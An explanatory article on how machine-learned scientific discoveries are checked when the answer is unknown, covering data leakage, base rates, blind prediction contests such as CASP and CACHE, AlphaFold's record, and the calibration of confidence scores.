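# How scientists check machine-learned discoveries when the answer is not known

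## What it means to check a discovery when nobody has the answer

In machine learning, a program takes its behaviour from data instead of from rules that a programmer wrote. Much of its early success came on questions that people could already answer, such as whether a photograph shows a cat. Scientists now also use it to propose things that nobody had before, such as the shapes of proteins, new crystals, formulas that fit measurements, accounts of how a drug works, and mathematical proofs. These proposals can be harder to check, because a wrong protein structure can look as plausible as a right one, while anyone can see that a dog has been mislabelled "cat". For a protein whose structure nobody has measured, scientists lack the *ground truth*, which is a correct answer established without the model's help.

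Scientists have several ways to check a discovery when the answer is not known, and these differ a good deal in which errors they can catch. All of them start from the ordinary way of testing a model and the weaknesses of that test.

### Training and testing

A model of this kind is a long formula with adjustable numbers called weights. Large models have billions of them. To train a model, researchers collect examples with known answers. The model computes an output for an example, and a "loss function" measures how far that output is from the known answer. An algorithm then shifts each weight slightly to reduce the loss. After enough repetitions, the outputs fit the examples.

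Fitting the training examples proves little, because a large enough model can memorise them. Researchers therefore keep some of their existing data out of training and test the model on these *held-out data*. When data are scarce, they often use cross-validation, which Zeng, Li and colleagues describe in *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning*. Researchers split the data into, say, five parts, train on four and test on the fifth, then repeat until each part has been used once for testing.

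Philosophers of science call the reasoning behind this "use novelty". The idea, as Champion recounts in *Strong Novelty Regained*, is that a fact gives a theory special support if the theorist did not use that fact to build the theory. Held-out data are facts that the model's makers did not use, or at least were not supposed to use, to build the model.

The AUC ("area under the curve") score is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case, such as a patient with the disease, above a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

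### What a good score leaves open

A held-out score averages over many cases of one kind, whereas a discovery is a single claim, often about a different kind of case and usually the most promising of a great many candidates.

Even a small change in the cases can lower a model's accuracy. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues built a new test set for ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, following the original collection procedure as closely as they could. Every model they tried lost 11 to 14 percentage points. Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, takes the drop as evidence that years of reusing one test set had inflated the old scores, while Recht's group attributed it to slightly harder pictures. Either way, the published accuracy did not hold for new photographs collected in nearly the same way. Scientists looking for new physics or new proteins apply models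 to cases that differ much more from the training data.

Picking the best of many candidates adds its own error. Roth measured it on 2,047 datasets by comparing a correct test with a deliberately flawed one. Training the same model from ten random starting points and reporting only the best result raised the AUC by 0.045 on average, with an increase in 92% of the datasets. The gain was almost entirely luck, and it disappeared once a dataset had about 5,000 rows. A discovery search deliberately makes the same kind of selection when it ranks thousands of candidates and keeps the top ones. Those candidates rank highly partly on merit and partly because the model's errors happened to favour them.

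The remaining trouble is *leakage*: any route by which information about the test answers reaches the model or its developers beforehand.

### Leakage

*Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023), a survey published in August 2023, made leakage a general worry. It gathered reviews from 17 fields that had adopted machine learning and counted 294 papers with errors. Kapoor and Narayanan found leakage in every field and sorted it into eight types under three headings. Some studies did not properly separate training data from test data. Others gave the model an input that reveals the answer, such as prescriptions for blood-pressure drugs in a study predicting high blood pressure. Others used test cases that were unlike the cases the claim was about. Kapoor and Narayanan regarded 294 as a lower bound, since most of the reviews had examined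 only the text of the papers, not the code.

Kapoor and Narayanan also rechecked research on predicting civil wars, where political scientists had reported that complex models did far better than logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. Of 124 papers, 12 made such predictions, tested them on separate data and shared all their code and data. Kapoor and Narayanan found errors in four of the 12, the same four that had claimed the complex models were better. After they corrected the errors, the advantage disappeared in three papers and shrank from 0.14 to 0.01 of AUC in the fourth. Several of the errors came from using training and test data together to fill in missing values. Roth found this type of step nearly harmless on ordinary tables, so a small average effect does not guarantee a small effect in a particular study.

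The problem has not clearly improved. The running list that the two keep, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had reached 648 papers in 30 fields by May 2024. Racz and Csukly (2026), in *Information leakage and performance overestimation in EEG-based schizophrenia detection*, reviewed 95 articles on diagnosing schizophrenia from electrical recordings of the brain. They found leakage in 74 of the 99 evaluations they could judge. The median best accuracy reported was 97% in evaluations with leakage and 86% in those without. They then tested models on public data with and without leakage, and in the worst case a model that scored 97% with leakage scored 65% without it.

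The usual culprit in that field is easy to overlook. Researchers cut each person's recording into short segments to get more examples, then deal the segments out at random, so that the same person lands in both the training and the test set. *Quantifying Subject-Identity Variance in Spectral EEG Features* isolates what happens next, using recordings from people with and without depression. The researchers trained a model only to recognise individuals, with no access to any diagnosis. When they afterwards looked up the diagnosis of each person the model had named, it "detected" depression with an AUC of 1.000. It had learned nothing about depression at all. (There may well be a real signal in those recordings: a properly separated test still gave 0.96.)

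Pooling many studies does not remove the problem, because the pooled estimate includes the inflated results. van de Mortel and van Wingen (2025), in *Data leakage in machine learning studies creep into meta-analytic estimates*, raised this concern about a published meta-analysis of brain scans and depression treatment. Comparisons between models can also mislead, because the rounds of a cross-validation share most of their training data and their scores are therefore not independent. Of the 210 high-profile biomedical studies that Zeng and colleagues examined, 204 used tests that assume independence. In simulations, such tests found a nonexistent difference 19% of the time on average, instead of the nominal 5%. The share of studies making this mistake did not fall between 2020 and 2025.

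### Held-out data, blind predictions and held-out experiments

Leakage is common because the person building the model usually has the answers on the same computer. Stricter arrangements exist, and examples from autism research show how they differ.

Ubaida, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *A Reproducible Benchmark for Leakage-Resistant Machine Learning on Multi-Site Brain Connectivity Graphs*, began with a program that diagnosed autism from brain scans and screening questionnaires, with a reported accuracy of 0.999. They traced the figure to five leaks. In the largest, two of the three data sources were questionnaires whose diagnosis was the sum of ten answers compared with a cut-off, and the model was given those ten answers. They then used scans of 871 people from 17 sites, training on 16 sites and testing on the one left out, for each site in turn. The AUC was 0.648. The researchers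 had all the diagnoses from the start, so they had to keep the test diagnoses out of the model themselves.

In a *blind prediction*, somebody else has the answer. Predictors submit before they can see it, and another party scores the predictions. Ubaida and colleagues report that the best entries in a public autism challenge of this kind reached an AUC of about 0.80 on a private set of cases. (The challenge used different people and scans, so comparing the 0.80 with the 0.648 does not show which method is better.) Blind prediction depends less on the researchers' discipline, because contestants cannot tune a model to diagnoses that the organisers withhold.

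In a *held-out experiment*, researchers fix the model and its predictions before anyone has the answer, and then someone makes a new measurement that could prove the predictions wrong. For autism, that would mean scanning people who had never been scanned before and having clinicians diagnose them without seeing the model's output. After the challenge closed, its organisers added data from an outside site, and the best AUC fell to 0.72. This is close to a held-out experiment, but it would count as one only if the scans and diagnoses were made after the entries were final.

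### Why most hits can be false

Even if a model has no data leakage and its error rates are known exactly, it may still be wrong about most of what it flags.

Take 1,000 candidate drugs, of which 10 really work. The model catches 90% of the real ones and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It therefore flags 9 working drugs and 5% of 990, or about 49.5, useless ones. The share of flagged candidates that are real is

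9 / (9 + 49.5) ≈ 0.15.

Of about 58 hits, 9 are real. If the same model, with the same error rates, were run on a test set of half working and half useless drugs, about 95% of its hits would be real. The difference comes from the *base rate*, the share of candidates that are real, which is usually low and often unknown in a search for something new.

Detecting more of the working drugs would barely help, since even if the model caught all 10, only 17% of its hits would be real. Cutting the false alarm rate from 5% to 0.5% would raise that figure to about 65%. A second test would raise it further. If the 58 hits went through a laboratory assay with the same error rates as the model, about 8 real drugs and 2 or 3 false ones would pass, making 77% of the remaining hits real. This assumes that the assay's errors are independent of the model's. If the same impurity causes false alarms in both,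 the second test adds very little.

### Where the answer is

What kind of second test is possible depends on where the answer is to be had.

Sometimes someone has measured the answer but not yet published it, so organisers can collect predictions before revealing it. CASP, the long-running contest in predicting protein structures, works this way.

More often, nobody has the answer but an experiment could find it. For example, a chemist can try to make a crystal that a model has proposed. Money and time limit this kind of checking. Working out a single protein structure in the laboratory can take months or years and cost $100,000 or more, according to Hill and Stein's *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (2026).

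Some answers are hard to find but easy to check. Finding the factors of a very large number may be beyond any existing computer, but multiplying proposed factors to check them takes an instant. Similarly, a computer can check a mathematical proof written in a formal language, however hard the proof was to find. When an answer can be checked this way, it doesn't matter how unreliable its source was.

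Sometimes there is no known answer against which to check an individual claim. Science News' *Why a data scientist warns against always trusting AI's scientific discoveries* (2019) reported a warning from the statistician Genevera Allen about programs that sort patients into groups. Such a program returns however many groups it is asked for, and no laboratory test can show that the number is correct. Researchers can, however, test the procedure. Allen suggested perturbing and reshuffling the data many times to see whether the same groups keep appearing. Physicists run their search on data that should contain no signal and count the false alarms, or hide a known signal in the data and see whether the search finds it. Such tests measure how far to trust a method, but they can miss a fault in the instrument that produced the data. The fault will affect every reshuffled copy too, so the groups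 it creates will look stable.

### Does it matter that nobody understands the model?

None of these checks requires anyone to know how the model reached its output, and usually nobody does. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) distinguishes the training process, which is transparent, from the trained network, which is opaque. Students write training code as an exercise, but no person can survey all the factors that govern what the trained network does. Many philosophers have taken this opacity as a reason for pessimism about discoveries made with such networks, though scientists have mostly continued to use them.

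Duede (2022) argues that the pessimists looked in the wrong place. Reconstructed as premises, the argument goes like this:

1. Nobody can inspect the reasons behind a trained network's output.
2. This weakens a scientific claim only if the case for the claim rests on the network having produced it.
3. How scientists came by an idea (the "context of discovery") is a separate matter from what entitles them to believe it (the "context of justification").
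4. In the successful cases the network supplied the idea, and scientists then established the claim by means that do not depend on the network.
5. So in those cases opacity takes nothing away from the justification.

Duede's two cases come from knot theory and the study of earthquake aftershocks. In the first, a network's predictions led mathematicians to a link between two ways of describing a knot, and they then proved a theorem about it. The proof does not rely on the network, so anyone who doubts the theorem can check it by reading the proof.

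The third premise is old. Mizrahi, in *AI4Science and the Context Distinction*, illustrates it with the chemist August Kekulé, who said that the ring shape of benzene came to him after a dream of a snake eating its own tail. The dream is not evidence for or against the ring. Mizrahi turns this distinction between where an idea comes from and what supports it into a rule: scientists should use opaque systems to generate ideas, but never to justify them.

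However, where an idea came from does affect how much testing it needs, as the drug example shows. A claim that is the best of a million machine-made candidates starts from a much lower base rate than a chemist's single considered guess, so an assay good enough for the guess may be too weak for the candidate. Researchers can allow for this without seeing inside the network, but they need to know how many candidates it screened.

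The fourth premise is the most vulnerable part of the argument, because most outputs never get an independent test. Zakharova (2025), in *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science*, makes this objection using AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind program that has predicted over 200 million protein structures. Most scientists who use a predicted structure accept it as correct, and the experiments that follow, on a drug molecule for instance, are not designed to confirm it. Hill and Stein report that about 130,000 distinct structures have been solved by experiment, under 0.1% of known proteins, and that laboratories have been adding new ones at almost the same rate since AlphaFold as before. At $100,000 each, testing all 200 million predictions would cost about $20 trillion. Duede allows for this objection in a footnote, which names protein folding as a case where opacity does hinder justification.

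Zakharova argues that AlphaFold's excellent record on structures people have checked is not enough to make a new prediction knowledge. If one lottery ticket in a million wins, someone who believes a given ticket will lose is almost certainly right, but still does not *know* it. Zakharova nevertheless concludes that AlphaFold's predictions can be scientific knowledge, on the grounds that the network contains a principle of folding that science as an institution possesses even if no human being does. This conclusion depends heavily on a principle nobody has seen. Zakharova grants that the network may have found a shortcut instead, and leaves the question open.

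The lottery troubles a working biologist less than a philosopher, since good odds are often enough for choosing the next experiment. But the odds for a particular protein are hard to know, because AlphaFold's record comes from proteins that somebody chose to measure, and unmeasured proteins may not resemble them. The network's opacity matters here because biologists cannot check whether its reasons for a prediction apply to an unfamiliar protein. They have to estimate its reliability by testing a sample of predictions and seeing whether the ones that fail have anything in common.

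## Blind prediction: protein structures

Much of AlphaFold's reputation comes from CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, a blind test that structural biologists have held every two years since 1994. A protein is a chain of small units called amino acids, or residues, which folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. Reading the order of the residues (the sequence) is far cheaper than measuring the shape, so biologists have tried for decades to compute the shape from the sequence. John Moult and Krzysztof Fidelis founded CASP to find out how well anyone could do this.

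### How a round works

CASP (2026) sets out the rules for the seventeenth round, CASP17, which ran in 2026:

1. Laboratories that expect to publish a structure soon tell the organisers about it, and keep the atomic coordinates to themselves for the time being.
2. The organisers publish the sequence. In 2026 they released targets from late April to the end of July.
3. Prediction groups submit models by a deadline, typically three days for automatic servers and longer for groups in which people intervene. A group may send up to five models of a target and marks one as its first choice.
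4. The groups also estimate how accurate their own models are.
5. When the experimental coordinates arrive, independent assessors compare the models with them.

Assessors may not compete in the category they judge, and contestants may not contact them directly. A group that does not describe its method cannot give a talk at the closing conference. The organisers put the predictions and the numerical results on their website, so an outsider can redo the scoring.

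The secrecy depends on timing, and some laboratories now solve structures so fast that the organisers planned a shorter prediction window for nucleic acids (DNA and RNA) in 2026. Groups can also still start from the published structure of a closely related protein, called a template. This is legitimate, since a biologist would do the same, but it means that a good score on a protein with well-studied relatives is weak evidence that the method will do well on a protein without them.

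### Scoring a model

To score a model, a program lays it over the experimental structure and measures how far each residue is from where it should be. The usual summary is GDT_TS, short for "global distance test, total score":

GDT_TS = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

P₁ is the percentage of residues within 1 ångström of their experimental position, P₂ the percentage within 2 ångströms, and so on. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and neighbouring residues in a chain sit about 3.8 ångströms apart. A residue's position here means that of its central carbon atom, so GDT_TS does not measure the placement of the side chains that stick out from the backbone.

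Suppose a chain has ten residues, and a model misplaces them by 0.4, 0.6, 0.9, 1.5, 1.8, 3, 3.5, 5, 7 and 12 ångströms. Three lie within 1 ångström, five within 2, seven within 4 and nine within 8. The score is (30 + 50 + 70 + 90) / 4 = 60. (The real program realigns the two structures for each cut-off, which this example skips.)

The tenth residue shows why CASP does not simply average the errors. The ends of a protein are often loose, and a model can misplace them but be excellent everywhere else. If that residue were 30 ångströms off instead of 12, the GDT_TS would still be 60. The root-mean-square error, a more familiar measure, would double from about 5 ångströms to 10. A stricter version of GDT_TS, called GDT_HA, halves each cut-off and would give the same model 40.

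As a rough guide, a random structure scores about 20, and a model that scores above 50 usually has the right overall fold. Researchers informally treat a score of 90 as competitive with experimental results.

### AlphaFold's two entries

Before AlphaFold, the better methods used evidence from evolution. When two residues touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often goes with a compensating mutation in the other. A program can compare versions of the protein from many species, find pairs of residues that change together, and infer that they are probably close to each other in the folded protein. This worked only occasionally. In 2014, correctly predicting the structure of one 256-residue protein with no usable template was considered outstanding.

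DeepMind entered its first AlphaFold in 2018. On the "free modelling" targets, which have no template, its median GDT_TS was 58.9, clearly ahead of the next best group's 52.5, but a typical model at that level has roughly the right fold and many wrong details. AlphaFold 2, entered in 2020, had a median of 92.4 over all targets and 87.0 on the free-modelling ones. The Decoder, a news site about AI, reports that it predicted 70 of nearly 100 targets as accurately as experimental methods could measure them.

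The jump was so large that the organisers worried that DeepMind might be cheating, as Robert Service reported in *Science* at the time. Andrei Lupas, one of the assessors, could check this with a protein whose structure could not have been leaked, because nobody knew it. His group had tried for ten years to work out the structure from X-ray measurements. These measurements record how strongly a crystal scatters X-rays in each direction, but not the phase of the waves, which is needed to reconstruct the shape. A nearly correct model can supply the phases, while a wrong one generally fits the data poorly. With AlphaFold's model, the group solved the structure in half an hour.

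### Complexes, and a shared method

Many proteins work only when several chains bind together in a complex, and predictions of these complexes improved the most in the 2022 round. *Impact of AlphaFold on structure prediction of protein complexes* covers 37 complexes from that round, for which the assessors evaluated 21,941 models. The groups produced high-quality models for about 40% of the targets, compared with 8% two years earlier. Most groups had used AlphaFold, whose code DeepMind had by then released, and the best groups beat the standard version by generating many more candidates and giving it better sets of related sequences. Predictions for antibodies remained weak, but only three of the 37 targets were antibodies bound to their antigens (the molecules they recognise), which is too few to judge how weak the predictions were.

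*Tertiary structure assessment at CASP15* (2023) reports the same pattern for single proteins in 2022. No group stood out, and most of the best ones used AlphaFold 2 in some way. So when dozens of groups agree on a structure, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because they may all be repeating one program's mistake.

The organisers responded to AlphaFold 2 by changing the test. They dropped three categories, including the one for refining rough models, and tried out new ones for RNA, proteins bound to small molecules, and proteins that switch between shapes. Laboratories that run a fixed benchmark cannot easily change it this way, and its scores tend to bunch up near the top until they no longer separate good methods from better ones.

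### The 2024 round

By 2024 (CASP16), results for single proteins were bunched in the same way. A domain is a compact part of a protein that folds more or less independently. *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* finds that contestants did not miss the fold of any domain in the round, and calls the progress since 2022 "very subtle". In CASP's *groups analysis*, the top entry, a server from the Yang laboratory, averages a GDT_TS of 87.6 over 84 domains, and the first four entries are within about half a point of each other. AlphaFold 2's 92.4 was a median over different proteins, so the lower figure does not mean predictions got worse.

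The finding that nobody missed a fold probably describes the best attempt at each target, because the Yang server scored below 40 on one of the 84 domains. A biologist who runs a single program will do a little worse. The sample is also small. If contestants had an independent chance *p* of missing each fold, the chance of no misses in 84 would be (1 − *p*)⁸⁴, which is still 5% when *p* is about 3.5%. A perfect record on 84 domains therefore cannot rule out a true miss rate of 3%. Among the 200 million structures AlphaFold has predicted, that rate would mean 6 million wrong folds, assuming that CASP's targets are a fair sample of all proteins, which they are not.

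The organisers concluded that performance had reached a plateau. For single domains, this is mostly because backbone predictions had little room left to improve. Predictions of complexes still had plenty of room, and *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* found that they improved moderately. It attributes this to the release of AlphaFold 3 during the round and to the very large numbers of candidate structures that top groups generated.

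A group that generates more candidates still has to choose one. In the assessment of complexes, the top two groups led clearly when the assessors counted each group's best model, but by much less when they counted only its first choice. Most groups in the monomer assessment were also poor at ranking their own models. *Evaluating Deep Learning Based Structure Prediction Methods on Antibody-Antigen Complexes* found that each doubling of the number of candidates added roughly the same amount to the chance that at least one was correct. Picking out the correct structure remained difficult for every method tested. In *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng, 2026), general-purpose AI coding agents with access to sequence and structure databases predicted structures reasonably well, but they chose between their own attempts barely better than chance.

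In 2022 the organisers also told contestants the stoichiometry of each complex, meaning how many copies of each chain it contains, which biologists often don't know. Abriata and Dal Peraro (2025), in *Practical outcomes from CASP16 for users in need of biomolecular structure prediction*, note that this information helps considerably. In 2024 the organisers tried withholding it in an additional phase, but few groups took part and the design had flaws, so the assessors learned little. In 2026 the organisers first released every protein target without the stoichiometry, then provided it in a second stage. This should show how much of the accuracy on complexes depended on knowing the stoichiometry.

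### Claims that did not hold up

By 2024, some researchers were claiming that deep learning, the family of methods that includes AlphaFold, had also solved the structures of nucleic acids. According to the organisers of CASP16, that round and a later public contest on the website Kaggle showed that the new methods were usually no better than classical ones, and that both failed badly when no related structure was available. Abriata and Dal Peraro add that the successes relied heavily on templates and on intervention by human experts. A group testing its own program on old RNA structures could easily have missed these weaknesses, because related structures would have been in its training data.

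The results for small molecules, which include most drugs, were mixed. Abriata and Dal Peraro found AlphaFold 3 promising, and better than many contestants, at placing a molecule in a protein. But they call predictions of affinity, which is how tightly the molecule binds, "currently totally unreliable". Drug developers need both predictions, since a molecule that fits the right pocket but binds weakly will have little effect at a tolerable dose.

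AlphaFold had trouble with antibodies for a reason that biologists understand fairly well. An antibody and its target have not evolved together over millions of years, so there are few paired mutations to show which residues touch. AlphaFold 3 depends less on such pairs than its predecessor, but in the antibody benchmark its accuracy still dropped considerably on complexes unlike those in its training data. In the 2024 round, one group exceeded a 60% success rate on antibody targets, well ahead of everyone else, without using AlphaFold as its main tool. Abriata and Dal Peraro attribute this to specialised docking methods, which search for ways to fit two molecular surfaces together. Blind scoring revealed the difference, whereas a biologist choosing a method by its general reputation would probably have picked AlphaFold for the one task where another approach was better.

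### The 2026 round

The organisers designed CASP17 to focus on these failures. They gave immune complexes (antibodies and related molecules bound to their targets) their own category, and asked for membrane proteins, very large complexes, and proteins with few known relatives. Contestants followed their lead, and part-way through the season CASP (2026) had counted 9,743 submissions for RNA and 10,724 for complexes of different proteins, but only 3,371 for the structures of single chains.

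Another category covered ensembles, the sets of shapes among which a flexible protein moves. Sometimes experimenters have a good structure for each shape, and the assessors can score predictions as usual. For other proteins, experimenters have only low-resolution measurements, such as the way a solution of the protein scatters X-rays. The assessors then calculate what measurements the submitted shapes would have produced and compare them with the actual ones. Several different ensembles may fit the same low-resolution data, so a good score on this comparison is weaker evidence than a high GDT_TS.

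The closing conference opened in Rome on 30 November 2026. Mao and Yang (2026), in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua that a joint team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputing Center in Tianjin took several first places. The team came first on single proteins, on predicting stoichiometry, on complexes overall and on immune complexes, the main area of failure in earlier rounds. On complexes of proteins with nucleic acids, it was first among the automatic servers. Its system, EnsembleFold, runs several prediction programs side by side and selects among their candidates. The team also came first in estimating the accuracy of models, which suggests that better selection was part of its success.

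Mao and Yang give ranks but not the underlying accuracy, and they don't cover small molecules or ensembles. Ranks are a poor guide to progress because CASP bases them on Z-scores, which measure how far a group's models are above the average of all the groups' models. The best group would come first whether it got 90% or 30% of the immune complexes right. To know whether antibodies are still a failure area, we would need the winner's success rate, to compare with the 60% of 2024, and some idea of whether the new targets were harder.

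The same caution applies to methods that beat AlphaFold on a handful of cases. *AI模型以更少数据精准预测RNA三维结构* (Zhang, 2026) reports that RNAbpFlow, a program from Virginia Tech that predicts RNA structures, got 12 of 14 targets right, while AlphaFold 3 got 8. Fourteen targets are too few to establish that RNAbpFlow is better, though it may well be, since it doesn't need a large collection of related sequences, and such collections are scarce for RNA. Even if RNAbpFlow solved everything that AlphaFold 3 solved and four more, the programs would differ on only those four targets. If the programs were equally good, all four would favor the same one by chance one time in eight. RNAbpFlow's developers planned to enter an improved version in CASP17, which had released 35 RNA targets by the time of the running count.

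### Which proteins get tested

The proteins that laboratories manage to measure are not typical ones. They must usually form good crystals or hold still enough for an electron microscope, so floppy proteins rarely appear in CASP, and neither do those that nobody has found interesting. The organisers then skew the selection further by asking for difficult cases. This makes the test better at finding weaknesses, but CASP's averages are not estimates of how often AlphaFold is right about a typical protein. (They could be too low for ordinary proteins and too high for strange ones.)

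The experimental answers can also be flawed. In 2022, many of the disagreements between models of single proteins and experiment occurred where molecules pressed against one another in the crystal or where the crystal data were blurred. The assessors warned against counting these disagreements as errors, because the model might be closer to the protein's shape in a living cell. They also cancelled four complexes that year after disagreeing with the experimenters about which contacts between chains were biological and which were accidents of crystal packing. As predictions approach the accuracy of experiments, more of the remaining disagreement will be of this kind, and GDT_TS cannot distinguish it from a model's mistakes.

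Two years is also a long time in this field. AlphaFold 3 came out in the middle of the 2024 round, so some groups could use it for only part of the season. A project called CAMEO runs a continuous alternative. The Protein Data Bank, the public archive of experimental structures, releases the sequences of new entries a few days before the structures, and CAMEO collects predictions from automatic servers in between. One week's CAMEO table covers ten targets, only one of them rated hard. One entry, apparently a baseline that looks up existing AlphaFold predictions, had models for seven of the ten, with an average of 87 out of 100 on lDDT, a measure of how well a model reproduces the distances between nearby atoms. A weekly test quickly reveals a broken server or a large improvement, but its targets are whatever laboratories deposit that week, mostly fairly easy ones, and no assessor looks into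 why a model failed.

### Who pays for it

Experimenters give CASP their structures without payment, but a good model can help them finish a difficult structure, as it did for Lupas. CASP's funding from the US National Institutes of Health ran out in 2025. Google DeepMind then made a one-time gift to keep CASP going for about 12 months, according to a report by the news site STAT that boboviz (2025) quoted on a protein-folding forum. Neither CASP nor Google DeepMind disclosed the amount.

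Most contestants build on DeepMind's program or try to beat it, and John Jumper, who led the work on AlphaFold 2, sits on CASP's scientific advisory board. So does David Baker, whose laboratory develops competing methods. A sponsor in that position could influence which categories the organisers choose or how they describe the results. It would have more trouble influencing the scores, since the assessors work elsewhere and anyone can recompute GDT_TS from the models and the published structures. The organisers have also been critical since the gift. In their description of CASP17, they call immune complexes "a major failure area for current deep learning methods" and list other weaknesses at length. The greater danger is probably that the funding ends and nobody runs the test.

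### Blind tests in chemistry

Other fields have copied the idea. Particle physicists have held a contest called the LHC Olympics. Since 1999, the Cambridge Crystallographic Data Centre has run blind tests in which chemists predict from a small molecule's diagram how it will pack into a crystal. Aureka (2026) reports that its winning design in AIntibody, a blinded antibody design contest whose results appeared in *Nature Biotechnology* in 2026, outperformed the best experimental result.

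CACHE, a series of challenges the Structural Genomics Consortium helped launch, applies blind prediction to drug discovery. The organisers name a protein, contestants choose compounds they think will bind to it, and a laboratory buys the compounds and tests them. Nobody has measured the binding when entries close, so CACHE is a held-out experiment as well as a blind prediction.

The first challenge concerned part of LRRK2, a protein involved in Parkinson's disease, for which no binding compound was known. Twenty-three teams chose a total of 1,955 compounds, of which 73 (3.7%) appeared to bind in a first assay. The teams then proposed close chemical relatives of those 73, since a real binder usually has relatives that also bind, and the laboratory tested these with a second kind of assay. Seven families of compounds passed, all binding rather weakly. Five of the seven successful teams had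 used deep learning at some stage, but they had also used various older techniques, so the result does not identify a single best method.

Most of the first hits thus led to nothing further, as one would expect when the base rate is low. When a group gets a protein wrong in CASP, the assessors can see the correct structure, but in CACHE the laboratory tests only the compounds that the teams chose. Suppliers offer billions of others, and nobody knows how many of those would have bound to LRRK2. The organisers can therefore count the teams' false alarms but not the binding compounds they missed.

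## Confidence scores and checks on a sample

CASP had about 150 targets in 2024, and nobody will ever measure most of AlphaFold's 200 million predicted structures. AlphaFold gives each part of a prediction a confidence score, which biologists can use to decide whether to rely on it. Biologists who want to draw a conclusion from thousands of predictions can also check a small sample and use the errors they find to correct the result.

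### What the scores measure

AlphaFold's main score, pLDDT, predicts lDDT, the measure of local distances that CAMEO uses. To compute lDDT, a program takes the pairs of atoms that lie within 15 ångströms of each other in the experimental structure. It finds the fractions of these distances that the model reproduces to within 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 ångströms, then averages the four fractions. If the fractions around one residue are 60%, 80%, 95% and 100%, its lDDT is about 84.

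Computing lDDT requires an experimental structure, which most proteins lack. *Characterizing the fragmentation of AlphaFold predictions* explains that DeepMind therefore trained part of AlphaFold 2 to estimate lDDT from the network's internal description of each residue, using known structures to provide the true scores. The estimate is called pLDDT. DeepMind calls a pLDDT above 90 "very high" confidence and one from 70 to 90 "high". According to *Emerging frontiers in protein structure prediction following the AlphaFold revolution*, scores below 50 tend to mark disordered stretches of protein, which have no fixed shape. AlphaFold 2 gives one score per residue, while AlphaFold 3 gives one per atom.

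*Fold or flop* stresses that pLDDT reflects only local accuracy. Suppose a protein has two compact domains joined by a flexible linker. AlphaFold could get both domains right but set them at the wrong angle, and a high pLDDT would still be correct for nearly every residue. A second score, the *predicted aligned error* (PAE), estimates errors in relative position. For residues *i* and *j*, it is the expected error in the position of *j*, in ångströms, when the predicted and true structures are lined up at *i*. If PAE is low within each domain but high between them, a biologist can trust the domains but not their arrangement.

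For complexes, AlphaFold condenses the errors between chains into a number from 0 to 1 called ipTM:

ipTM = the highest value, over all residues *i*, of the average of 1 / (1 + (PAEᵢⱼ / d₀)²)

The average runs over the residues *j* in the other chains, and d₀ is a distance that depends on the chains' length. An expected error of zero contributes 1 to the average, an error of d₀ contributes ½, and a very large error contributes almost nothing.

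### How to test calibration

A score is *calibrated* if the stated confidence agrees with how often the predictions turn out right. Suppose a program gives 60 complexes a 0.9 chance of being correct, and 45 of them (75%) are. It gives another 40 a chance of 0.3, and 12 of them (30%) are correct. The expected calibration error is the average gap between stated and actual rates, weighted by the number of cases:

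0.6 × |0.90 − 0.75| + 0.4 × |0.30 − 0.30| = 0.09.

Researchers also use the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for correct, 0 for wrong). The Brier score here is 0.21. Lower is better for both measures. A program that gave all 100 complexes a probability of 0.57 would be perfectly calibrated but would not help researchers choose among them, so they also report AUC, which depends only on how the probabilities rank the complexes.

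pLDDT is an estimate of accuracy, not a probability, so assessors compare it directly with the actual lDDT. Fadini, Studer and Read (2025), in *Model Quality Assessment for CASP16*, did this for 54 groups on 93 protein domains. They scored the size of the gap between the two numbers, because biologists read the numbers themselves. (If a group's scores were all 20 points too high, they could still correlate perfectly with the truth.) The methods that used AlphaFold 3's per-atom scores did best. They were also the most useful to experimenters, who can give the more confident parts of a model more weight when fitting it to their data. *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* likewise found AlphaFold 3 better than AlphaFold 2 particularly at estimating confidence and choosing between models.

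Choosing among many similar models was less reliable. In one CASP16 task, groups had to pick the best five from up to 8,040 AlphaFold models of each target. In *Highlights of model quality assessment in CASP16*, Fadini, Adiyaman and colleagues (2025) list a method that ranked first on complexes of identical chains but 21st on complexes of different chains. They also warn that "consensus" methods, which favour models that resemble the others, do better in CASP than they would in ordinary use, because a biologist rarely has many independently made models to compare.

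By 2026, CASP considered model builders' own accuracy estimates "consistently reliable" and no longer asked outside groups to judge models of single proteins. It began testing self-assessment for nucleic acids and for proteins with small molecules attached, where the predicted structures are often poor. According to Mao and Yang, the Nankai and Tianjin team's first place in accuracy estimation covered all three sets of models. Wei Zheng, who leads the Nankai group, had also worked on the method that came first in 2024 at judging the overall shape of complexes. The team's result is therefore unlikely to be luck, though its scores could still be badly calibrated.

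### A good ranking can be a bad probability

Biologists often read an ipTM of 0.8, an AlphaFold confidence score, as an 80% chance that a predicted complex is right. Sagadinov, Viliuga and Elofsson (2026), in *Calibrating AlphaFold confidence scores for interface quality*, tested whether this is correct on 62,681 AlphaFold 3 models of antibodies bound to their targets. They scored each model by DockQ, which measures from 0 to 1 how well the contact between the partners matches experiment. A model counts as acceptable at 0.23 or above and as high quality at 0.80 or above.

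ipTM ranked the models well, with an AUC of about 0.93 at either cut-off. As a probability, however, it had a calibration error of 0.15 for acceptable quality and 0.33 for high quality. It could hardly have been right for both, since a complex is less likely to pass a strict test than a lax one. Sagadinov and colleagues then used older complexes to fit a curve for each cut-off that converts ipTM into a chance of success. The curve never falls as ipTM rises, so it leaves the ranking intact apart from ties. On newer complexes it cut the errors to 0.03 and 0.01.

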